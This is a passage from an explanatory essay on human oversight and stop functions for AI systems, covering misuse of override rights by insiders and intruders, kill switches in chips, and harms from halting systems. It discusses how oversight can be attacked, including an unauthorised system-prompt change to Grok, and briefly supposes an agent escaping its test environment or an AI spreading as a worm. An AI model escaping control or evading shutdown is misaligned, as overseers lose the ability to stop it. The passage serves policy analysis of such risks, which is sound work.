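In most of these systems, a person decides first and the system then issues a warning, whereas the AI that lawmakers have in mind produces a decision for a person to review. A doctor can override a medication alert with one click and carry on, but overriding an AI system that ranks applicants or refuses claims takes extra work. People tend to make a habit of whatever is quickest, which for most AI outputs is approval, as it was for users of coding agents.

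Routine overriding is therefore most likely where AI interrupts people, for example by flagging payments as fraud, blocking a command or warning a doctor. The hospital evidence should apply fairly directly to these cases, including the finding that false alarms cause much of the problem. A more accurate AI system would raise fewer false alarms, but each careless dismissal would be riskier because a larger share of the alerts would be real.

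The ICE case shows that the extra work does not always deter people from overriding. Officers had to explain their objections in writing and still objected to about a fifth of low-risk scores in 2015 and 2016. Overseers who reject an AI system's purpose may resist it in the same way, however good its outputs are.

AI could also speed up the kind of change ICE made to its detention tool, which took years and 19 versions to bring into line with its staff. A developer could do the same by training a model on overseers' corrections, without anyone having to put the change in writing, and the model would learn the overseers' prejudices along with their knowledge.

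Data on routine overriding of deployed AI are still scarce, and much of the recent hospital research concerns older, rule-based alerts. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a plan to measure how doctors respond to a machine-learning alert about the risk of opioid overdose. The researchers will count how often doctors accept the suggested order for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. They will also count how often doctors click "Accept" but leave the order unsigned, an override that would look like agreement if only clicks were counted.

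## Misuse of override rights by insiders and intruders

Most of the people who overrode machines badly in the cases so far were trying to do their jobs, but an override right is also useful to people who want to steal, sabotage or take revenge. Ditz and colleagues argue that human oversight gives such people a new target, because an organisation that relies on overseers for safety has to protect the overseers as well as the AI. They warn that if it doesn't, oversight may increase the risks it is meant to reduce.

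### What an attacker could go after

Ditz and colleagues treat oversight as if it were a piece of software and apply threat modelling to it. In this standard security exercise, analysts map a system, work out who may do what, and look for ways to abuse each part. They rank everyone involved by privilege, which in their model includes the right to intervene. From least to most privileged, the ranking is:

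| Who or what | Role |
|---|---|
| Outside advisory board | Issues guidelines, with no rights inside the system |
| Users | Send inputs, receive outputs and report problems to the overseer |
| AI system | Has the rights it needs for its task |
| Overseers | Monitor the AI system, correct it and stop it |
| Managers | Instruct overseers, receive their reports and may enter the oversight system |

Overseers' login details and any personal data they use, such as patients' records, need protection. Ditz and colleagues would also protect the confidentiality of information, the correctness of data and the availability of systems, which are the usual aims of computer security. They would also protect Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer: knowledge, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

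Adding those conditions widens what counts as an attack. Stealing an overseer's password is an attack, but so is falsifying what the overseer sees, blocking the network so that a stop command never arrives, or bribing or threatening the overseer. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) makes a similar point about people who approve the work of AI agents. Unless the system gives them enough evidence to judge that work, approval becomes an "accountability ritual", which attackers can exploit.

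Ditz and colleagues propose six safeguards as a minimum. Organisations should monitor their networks for intrusions, encrypt data, and filter out floods of malicious traffic. They should keep a clear record of the AI system's components and training data, so that tampering is easier to spot. They should hire a "red team", an independent group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. They should also train overseers to recognise impostors, report threats through a protected channel, and declare conflicts of interest.

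Ditz and colleagues use the example of an AI system that helps an eye clinic diagnose retinal disease. The clinic could let its computers accept only registered USB devices, and tell staff never to leave patients alone with the equipment. Ditz and colleagues admit that banning all outside devices might make the system unusable. The doctors are a harder problem because they both use the AI and oversee it. A doctor who reports that the AI misread a scan may have to reveal that she accepted the wrong reading earlier. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight so that no doctor is the only check on her own work.

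Ditz and colleagues list what could go wrong without estimating how often it does, and leave each organisation to rank the threats by ease and damage. Their safeguards work better against outsiders than insiders, since encryption doesn't stop an overseer who has logged in properly. They warn that a bribed overseer who can edit the logs can hide the evidence, but none of their six safeguards is specifically meant to stop overseers from editing logs. Managers rank highest in their model and the advisory board can only advise, so nobody has the power to intervene against a dishonest manager.

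### How insiders come to do harm

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Malicious insiders act for personal gain or over a grievance, such as a missed promotion or a dismissal. Careless insiders know the rules and ignore them, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. Others make mistakes. CISA also warns about insiders who work with outside criminals, and about contractors and vendors.

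Some insiders act under threat. Ditz and colleagues distinguish them from insiders who take bribes, because a bribe changes what the overseer wants, while a threat takes away the overseer's control over their actions. This matters for prevention because a threatened overseer would probably welcome a safe way to report the threat, but a bribed one does not want to report anything.

Deliberate abuse requires access and a motive, and an override law guarantees that someone has the access. Such abuse is difficult to detect because the abuser uses a valid password and a function that works as intended, and often gives a plausible reason. Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that it is "incredibly difficult" to tell whether someone with legitimate credentials is acting out of malice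 or by mistake.

Abusive overrides are harder to identify reliably because they are rare. Suppose a benefits office records 1,000 overrides a year, five of them abusive. If an auditor's test flags 80 percent of the abusive overrides and 5 percent of the honest ones, it will flag four abusive overrides and about 50 honest ones. Anyone who treated a flag as proof of abuse would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

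Overseers have the most direct access, but many can change only one case at a time, and their motives are likely to be personal. For example, a clerk might approve a friend's claim. Managers can misuse overrides without a login, since a manager under pressure to cut spending can tell clerks to reverse the system's more generous awards. Each reversal will go on record as a clerk's own judgement. Managers can also suppress overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres.

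Vendor staff may be able to do the most damage, since one change to the product can alter outputs for every customer. Customers often can't see such a change. The AI Act's cybersecurity duty in Article 15 is also poorly suited to misuse by vendor staff, because it concerns unauthorised third parties.

These risks can exist without override laws. Clerks could favour their friends when benefits offices kept paper files, and vendor staff need access to maintain their products whatever the law says. An overseer may also notice that someone at the vendor has tampered with the system.

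### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings Airbus left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes what happened. The captain left the cockpit half an hour into the flight. Less than 30 seconds after the door closed, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About four minutes after the captain had left, someone outside tried to get in, first using the keypad, then calling on the interphone, and finally pounding on the door. The co-pilot kept it locked until the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

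The cockpit door lock had an emergency procedure, a form of break-glass access, in case the pilots were unconscious. Cabin crew could type in a code that sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then unlocked the door for five seconds. But a pilot inside could cancel the request by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and he could do this as often as he liked.

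Regulators required reinforced doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because they assumed the danger would come from the passenger cabin. BEA found that they never fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, even when they later refined the rules. Such a threat had already caused a crash in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner, alone in the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend into the ground while someone knocked on the door, killing 33 people.

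The BEA considered cockpit doors that a pilot could open from outside with a key or a fingerprint, but every design either weakened protection against attackers or added cost for little or no gain in security. The agency judged that attackers were the greater danger and recommended no change to the doors.

Three days after the crash, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or find an equivalent measure. In practice, a flight attendant would enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left. BEA thought this would make a suicide harder, because the attendant could open the door and might deter the pilot by being there. But the rule could not rule out suicide. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew into the ground with his co-pilot beside him. The rule also let one more person into the cockpit, which BEA considered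 a possible security risk.

Airlines and pilots disliked EASA's recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. An EASA survey in early 2016 drew nearly 3,800 responses, 86 percent of them from individual pilots. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) reduced these to a weighted group of 268 so that pilots would not dominate the results. In that group, 165 did not consider the measures effective and appropriate, while 81 did. Respondents who saw new risks mentioned security, distraction and the workload of cabin crew. In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks.

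EASA reversed this decision in May 2026. Its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two people in the cockpit, and cites experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the policy is mandatory, and at European airlines that adopted it voluntarily. The risks that respondents had feared did not outweigh the benefits. EASA's main concern now is a pilot who falls ill while alone, and it still considers deliberate acts very unlikely. National authorities may accept an equally safe alternative.

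The cockpit lock resembles a mandated override because the law required a function that let one person overrule everyone else, and the co-pilot used it for a purpose its designers had not planned for. He brought the aircraft down with the ordinary autopilot controls, and the lock stopped others from correcting him. An AI system would have the same weakness if its overseer could halt it and also prevent anyone else from restarting it.

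Because the law required the cockpit door, an assessment of the mandate should include both the harm the door caused and any hijackings it prevented, although nobody can count the latter.

### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. A 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, and he began to sabotage the company's systems. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, by August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers and stopped people from logging in. He also deleted colleagues' profile files.

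Lu then wrote a program that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, its list of user accounts. He called the program "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". The company disabled his account on September 9, 2019, and the program ran, affecting thousands of users around the world. The sabotage as a whole cost the company hundreds of thousands of dollars. In August 2025 a judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

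The Justice Department in Washington says that the company had put Lu on leave that day, while the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, says in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* that the company had dismissed him. Either way, the company triggered the damage when it took the sensible precaution of disabling his account. CISA seems to have had such departures in mind when it revised its insider guide in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new edition adds material on "adverse employee separations".

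The case is weak evidence against override laws, because no law required the kill switch and the company didn't know it had one. Lu had the access and skill to build it himself, and people like him can do the same whether or not their employers install an official stop function. A required stop function would mainly help less skilled saboteurs, who could use it without writing any code. Its misuse would also be easier to investigate, since the company would know where it was and who could use it.

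The case shows how grievance, access and poor detection combine. The company had already reduced Lu's access, but he kept enough to plant his code weeks before the program ran. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain more privileges, hide running processes and delete files quickly.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that early on May 14 someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the chatbot's answers around the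 clock.

The company gives the model these instructions, known as a system prompt, with every conversation. Changing them takes a few lines of plain language and no retraining. Unlike an ordinary override, a new prompt can alter millions of outputs before the model produces them.

This case is technically the closest of the three to AI oversight, but it has the least to do with legal requirements. Any company that runs a chatbot needs to be able to edit its instructions, so no mandate created that power. The case is better evidence about vendor staff, since one person got past a review process and changed what a widely used product told the public.

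Users noticed quickly because the answers were strange. A subtler change might have lasted much longer. If someone at a hiring-software firm told the model to mark down applicants with career breaks, no single ranking would look absurd, and a recruiter at any one client company would see too few cases to notice the pattern.

### Wiretaps that intruders took over

Override laws are too new to have a record of intruders abusing them, but wiretapping laws are much older. Many countries require phone companies to build in a way for the police to listen to calls when a court or another authority allows it, a capability known as lawful interception. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 imposes this duty. Like an override, lawful interception is a power over a system that the law reserves for a few authorised people.

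*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how intruders in Greece took over interception functions meant for police wiretaps. The functions were part of the software in Vodafone Greece's Ericsson telephone switches, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program that the police would have used to manage wiretaps and that would have kept records of them. In 2004 the intruders planted their own code in the switches and used the dormant functions to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to a set of prepaid phones. They went undetected until early 2005, when a fault in their code stopped some text messages from being delivered.

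Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who the intruders were or whether someone inside the company had helped them. Vodafone had the intruders' code removed as soon as it found out, which warned them and destroyed evidence. Vodafone was not using the interception functions, which were present because Ericsson built them into a product it sold in many countries. A legal requirement in one country can therefore create an opening for intruders in another.

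A larger case came to light in the United States in October 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and might have reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. The next month, the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Information about wiretaps is valuable to a foreign spy agency because it may reveal which of its agents the FBI has found.

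It would be wrong to blame the 1994 law for the whole breach. The FBI and CISA did not say that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and phone companies keep call records for their own reasons.

Fifteen computer scientists and security experts set out the general argument in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), when the FBI wanted guaranteed access to encrypted messages. They objected that such access would force companies to give up good practices, such as deleting encryption keys after use. It would also make systems more complicated and therefore more prone to flaws. Whoever held the keys would become an obvious target, and one theft could expose everyone's messages.

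### How far the comparison holds

Someone who captures a stop function gains much less than someone who captures a wiretap, because a stop command reveals no information and people notice when a system stops. The Athens intruders listened to calls for months, but hospital staff would know within minutes that their diagnostic system was off. They could often restart it, whereas nobody can take back a recorded call. A stop function is therefore of little use to a spy, but far more useful to an extortionist or to a hostile government that wants to disrupt a power grid at a chosen moment.

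The objections in *Keys Under Doormats* also apply to stop functions, but to different degrees. A stop function does not require anyone to keep old encryption keys or weaken the protection of messages. It adds some complexity, though probably less than a system that has to find, decrypt and deliver particular conversations. The objection that special access creates an attractive target for attackers applies almost unchanged.

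Changing individual outputs resembles wiretapping more than halting the system does, because it can go unnoticed for a long time. An intruder with a loan officer's password could approve two fraudulent loans a week, and the approvals would look like ordinary disagreements with the system. The intruder could also read the information the officer uses to judge applications, such as income and debts. The power to change individual outputs may therefore need stronger protection than the power to halt the system, even though it sounds milder.

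The risk of misuse depends largely on where the override can be operated from. An attacker has to enter the building to press a stop button on a factory wall. The AI Act requires a stop button or a similar procedure, but not one that works from outside the organisation. The comparison with wiretaps is strongest for controls that an outsider must be able to operate remotely, because the credentials for those controls have to be held somewhere outside the operator's control.

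### Kill switches in chips

Politicians and chipmakers argued about that kind of control in 2025. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill to make chips report their location and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip.

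Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied to both governments on August 5 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would make customers abroad stop trusting American technology. He accepted that phones can be tracked and wiped remotely, but argued that this is different because the owner chooses to use those functions.

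The worry about a single point of failure is sound, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 500 companies use the same system and eight people in each can stop it. If each person has a 1 percent chance per year of losing their credentials to an attacker who then uses them, about 39 of the 500 companies will suffer a stoppage each year. If instead only eight people at the vendor can stop the system, and each can stop it for everyone, the average is still 39 companies a year. But nothing happens in about 12 years out of 13, and in the remaining year the system stops at all 500 companies at once. Attackers would also try much harder to get the vendor's credentials, so the risk per person would probably be higher than 1 percent.

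Reber's historical example, the Clipper chip, is less convincing. The US government promoted this encryption device in 1993, with a spare key kept for the authorities. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users encrypt their messages while shutting the government out. The flaw was a good reason to doubt that the scheme would work, but it did not let hackers read anyone's messages.

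Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It wanted to keep selling to China, where a suspected kill switch could have ended its business, and it also makes money on chips that are later smuggled there. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and security experts with no such interest have made similar ones. But it may explain why Reber concentrated on kill switches, the easiest proposal to attack, when some of the others were milder.

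One milder proposal is to verify a chip's location without being able to switch the chip off. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An attacker who took over the server might learn or falsify the chip's location but could not disable it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

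*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) argues that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. A chip could carry a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so nobody would have to send it a command to stop. That removes the danger of someone misusing such a command, but whoever controls the renewals can still stop the chip by withholding them. An attacker who disabled the renewal service for long enough would stop every chip that depended on it.

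Nvidia's objection applies much less to the AI Act, which gives the stop function to the organisation that uses the system. By Reber's own distinction, that is closer to a phone's remote wipe than to a kill switch. The objection applies more to vendors that can withdraw a service from all their customers, as many already can without any law requiring it.

Nvidia also holds sensitive credentials. In 2022, hackers stole certificates that the company had used to sign software, and criminals then used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. The theft supports Reber's warning about central credentials, but it also means that the risks of a chip control should be compared with those Nvidia's customers already accept.

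## When stopping the system causes harm

Stopping a system can hurt people even when an honest overseer orders it for a good reason. A lawnmower is safe once someone switches it off, but a ventilator has to keep running because a patient needs it to breathe. For many systems, whether stopping is safe depends on the timing. Switching off an autopilot, for example, is harmless while the plane is at the gate but could be dangerous just before landing.

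Sometimes the stopped machine is itself the hazard, like a crane that loses power with a load hanging over the pavement. In other cases people lose something they were relying on. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a halt in a safe state without defining one, so designers have to work out what it means for each system:

| System | What an abrupt stop could do | A reasonable safe state |
|---|---|---|
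| Factory press | Let the raised ram fall on someone's hands | Ram lowered or blocked, motor off |
| Driverless car | Leave the car in a junction or on a railway crossing | Stationary, out of traffic, with nobody under it or trapped by it |
| Hospital triage tool | Leave urgent patients unsorted in the queue | Nurses sorting every patient by hand, including those the tool had not reached |
| Model that other services use | Make all those services fail at once | Each service running on a fallback or safely closed |

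A manufacturer can build into a press most of what it needs to stop safely, such as a brake. For the triage tool and the shared model, reaching a safe state depends mostly on what people do after the software stops. The triage tool's provider can't build that into the product, because the provider doesn't decide how many nurses are on shift.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers faced this problem in factories long before AI. The European standard EN 60204-1 has three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* defines as follows:

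- Category 0 cuts power to the machine's moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An immediate power cut can be less safe than it sounds because it gives up control over how the machine stops. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as possible. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path.

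Cutting the power can also be dangerous when a machine holds up a heavy part, because often only a brake inside the motor then keeps the part from falling, and wear or oil can weaken that brake. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021) therefore prefers a category 1 stop, in which the motor slows the load and the brake only has to hold it. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen et al., 2019) calls cutting the power the simplest way to protect someone reaching into a machine, but says it is often impossible, for example when a worker has to clear a fault while the machine runs.

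Category 2 suits robots that work beside people. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes a robot that stops but keeps its power when a worker comes near, then resumes once the worker has left. But according to a manual from the motor maker JVL, the European standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them after assessing the risks. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* reports that the American standard allowed only category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision.

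The categories carry over to software fairly well. Suppose an AI agent is moving 10,000 patient records from an old database to a new one. If an overseer kills the process immediately, as in category 0, one record may be left half written after its old copy has been deleted. In a category 1 stop, the agent would finish or undo the current transfer and then lose its access. In a category 2 stop, it would pause, keep its access, and wait for instructions.

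An overseer can rely on a controlled stop only if the system's controls still work. If an attacker has taken over the agent and is using it to delete records, the overseer should cut it off immediately, even if this damages a few records. If the agent is making mistakes in one field, the overseer can let it finish the current record before stopping it.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless robotaxi in San Francisco made a crash much worse by moving toward a safer place to stop. The car was operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

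A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at almost 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove towards the kerb and dragged her 20 feet underneath it.

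Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. It stopped only because its wheels were slipping against the woman's body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

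The car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that this term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. Pulling over is sensible after a puncture, but after a collision it is safe only if the car has detected where everyone is, and this one had lost track of the pedestrian. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every pedestrian is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it.

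No overseer ordered this stop, so the case is not evidence that people misuse stop functions. A human veto would probably have helped, because the remote staff could see and hear the collision, and waiting for them would have blocked one lane for a short time. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted to clear the road quickly because the city had criticised the company over cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

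### Waymo and the power cut

Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, had the opposite problem on December 20, 2025, when a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets already jammed. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

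A backlog of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, waits are short. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 cars after 15 minutes. A car that sends a request at that point will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software and remote staff deal with each car separately. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

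Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That seems right for a dark traffic light, although waiting for a person is right after a collision. Stopping to ask when in doubt would have protected the pedestrian in the Cruise case, but it caused part of the jam in the Waymo case. Waymo's account leaves out how many cars stalled and for how long, so it is hard to judge how much they added to the congestion that the dark traffic lights would have caused anyway.

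### How an expected halt changes behaviour

People may also act differently because they expect a stop. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a steep fall, to give investors time to calm down. China introduced one in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, fell 5 percent from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 percent.

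The market hit both limits on the first day of trading, January 4. The first halt began at 1:12 pm, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, and by 1:33 pm the market had closed. On January 7 trading stopped at about 9:42 am. The index reached the 7 percent limit only a minute after trading resumed, the broadcaster DW reported, and the market closed for the day half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night. Its spokesman said that the mechanism was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

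Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, model how this can happen. Their market closes once the share price falls to

(1 − *α*)*S₀*,

where *S₀* is the opening price and *α* is the largest fall allowed. Some investors are more optimistic than others, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. If the market closes, they can't sell, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. So as the price nears the limit, they sell early to reduce their debts. Their selling pushes the price down and makes it more likely to reach the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

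Based on their model, Chen and colleagues warn that a regulator who sets *α* using price records from before the circuit breaker will underestimate how often the market will reach the limit, and may set the limit too tight. The published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds data that support the model's predictions. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) also cites research on Egypt's stock market, where investors rushed to sell as prices approached the threshold.

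By design, the 2017 model leaves out panic and missing information, the problems that circuit breakers exist to solve, so it mainly measures their drawbacks. Other evidence is more favorable. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU trading venues in 2016. Prices were significantly less volatile after a halt, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Markets Media reports similar findings from the World Federation of Exchanges on four American halts in March 2020, though the federation represents the exchanges that run circuit breakers.

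China's design probably caused much of the trouble. With only two percentage points between the limits, investors who had just been through a 15-minute halt knew that the market could soon close for the day. The American limits are 7, 13 and 20 percent. On October 27, 1997, American stock prices also fell rapidly after a 30-minute halt, and the market closed early. Regulators responded by setting the limits much further apart.

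An AI shutdown could have a magnet effect, with customers rushing to act before it, if they saw it coming and stood to lose by waiting. Companies that expected a vendor to withdraw a model might overload it by starting all their urgent jobs at once, or might all move to a competitor at the same time. A sudden stop avoids this rush but gives a hospital that relies on the model no time to call in extra nurses. There is not yet good evidence on how AI customers would behave.

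### Where someone can cut off an AI system

The damage also depends on which part of the technology someone switches off. In November 2026, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji set out the options in *AI Kill Switches*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They call each place where someone could intervene a "level", and the levels range from chips and buildings up to software and communications. A level's "intervention owner" is whoever has technical control there, which may not be the company that developed the model.

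Each level offers narrow and broad measures. At the network level, an operator could block one address or disconnect many. At the level of physical infrastructure, it could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. For a model that a vendor runs in a rented data centre, the choices might look like this:

| Measure | Who would probably control it | Who else it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Close one customer's account | The vendor | That customer's own users |
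| Block one network address | A network operator or the vendor | Other people who share the address |
| Disconnect one chip | The data centre's operator | Anyone else whose work is running on it |
| Withdraw the model | The vendor | Every service that depends on it |
| Cut power to the data centre | The data centre's operator | Every tenant, including those that don't use the model |

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the vendor may only need to restrict that person's access. If an agent has escaped its test environment without the deployer's knowledge, several companies may have to take broader measures together. Before ordering a stop, officials would need to know the source of the incident, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

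Officials could shut down a data centre, harm all its customers and still fail to contain an AI, because a copy of the model could be running somewhere else. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, gives the example of an AI that spreads a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, so that someone would have to stop every copy at the same time.

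### What happens to services that depend on a model

Papernot also warns that as institutions and businesses come to rely on AI, cutting off its computing power will stop many legitimate functions too. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. Detailed public accounts of how the effects of a model's shutdown spread are scarce, but a hypothetical case shows what such a plan would have to cover.

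Suppose a vendor withdraws a widely used model that a hospital relies on to rank emergency patients by urgency. If the hospital's software puts patients without a score at the bottom of the list, someone with chest pain may wait behind someone with a sprained ankle. If the software raises an alarm instead, nurses can rank patients by hand. But if 30 patients arrive each hour and each takes five minutes to rank, this takes three nurses. If the hospital has kept only one nurse for this work, she can rank 12 patients an hour, and after two hours 36 will be waiting to be ranked.

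A bank uses the same model to check payments for fraud. If the model is shut down, the bank could let all payments through until it is running again, which helps thieves, or block them all, which leaves customers unable to buy medicine. A better fallback would be to approve small payments under a few simple rules and hold large ones for staff to review. Someone has to write those rules before the shutdown and keep them up to date.

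Even the plan that looks best, switching automatically to another vendor's model, can fail when many companies do it at once. Suppose an online shop's customer service software switches this way, and thousands of other companies have the same plan. Three vendors each handle 100 units of traffic and can handle up to 120. When one stops, its 100 units move to the other two, which have room for only 40 more between them. The remaining 60 fail, or the service slows for everyone, including companies that never used the withdrawn model. The shop could have tested its fallback every week without discovering this, because no other companies were switching during the tests.

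Restarting the system can cause trouble too. If every customer sends its backlog of requests as soon as the model returns, the model may fail again. A hospital whose nurses ranked patients by hand during the outage also has to merge their list with the model's new one, and the two lists may differ on which patients are urgent.

This does not mean the vendor should have kept the model running. If the model had been ranking heart attacks as minor complaints, a few hours of slow manual work would have been much safer than leaving it on.

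### Making stops less harmful

Defenders of stop functions can reply that most of this harm comes from poor preparation and that graduated measures, tested fallbacks and rehearsals would reduce it, and the cases mostly support them.

A graduated response starts with the narrowest measure likely to work. If the triage tool goes wrong only with children, the hospital can switch it off for children and keep using it for adults. The steps have to be far enough apart for people to react between them, and China's were too close together. The trigger also matters. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a mathematical model that halting trading when prices become too volatile, rather than when they reach a fixed level, weakens the magnet effect. Starting with a narrow measure is also risky, because an attacker can exploit the time it takes to find out that the measure has failed.

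Fallbacks need testing under realistic conditions. For some machines with raised loads, DGUV calls for an automatic brake test at least once every eight hours or every shift. It also warns that a brake that can hold a stationary load in a test may still be slow to stop a moving one. Similarly, a hospital that practises without its triage tool on a quiet Sunday does not learn whether its nurses could cope without it during a flu epidemic. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well in smaller power cuts, but that did not show how they would work in a larger one.

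Cruise had a written plan for responding to accidents, but its staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive", according to one of the reports the company commissioned. The contractors in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team did not get a clear account of it until more than six hours after the crash. Koopman recommends regular practice and a script for what remote staff must pass on, and he found no mention of such training in the reports. After the power cut, he also said regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

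No one yet knows how much these measures would reduce the harm from stopping an AI system. Finance has measurements of what happens after a halt, but the advice on robotaxis and AI models rests mainly on engineering judgement. Preparation is also expensive. A hospital that keeps three nurses trained and available to rank patients by hand gives up much of the saving that made the triage tool attractive, and it will be under pressure to cut those nurses each year that the tool runs without trouble.

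## Shutdown orders by governments and vendors

A shutdown order is a government's binding instruction to a company to limit or stop an AI system. A hospital can choose when to stop its own triage tool, but it has no say if the vendor withdraws the underlying model, whether voluntarily or under a shutdown order. The United States issued such an order in June 2026 under a law written for other purposes, and some members of Congress now want a law specifically for these orders.

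### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

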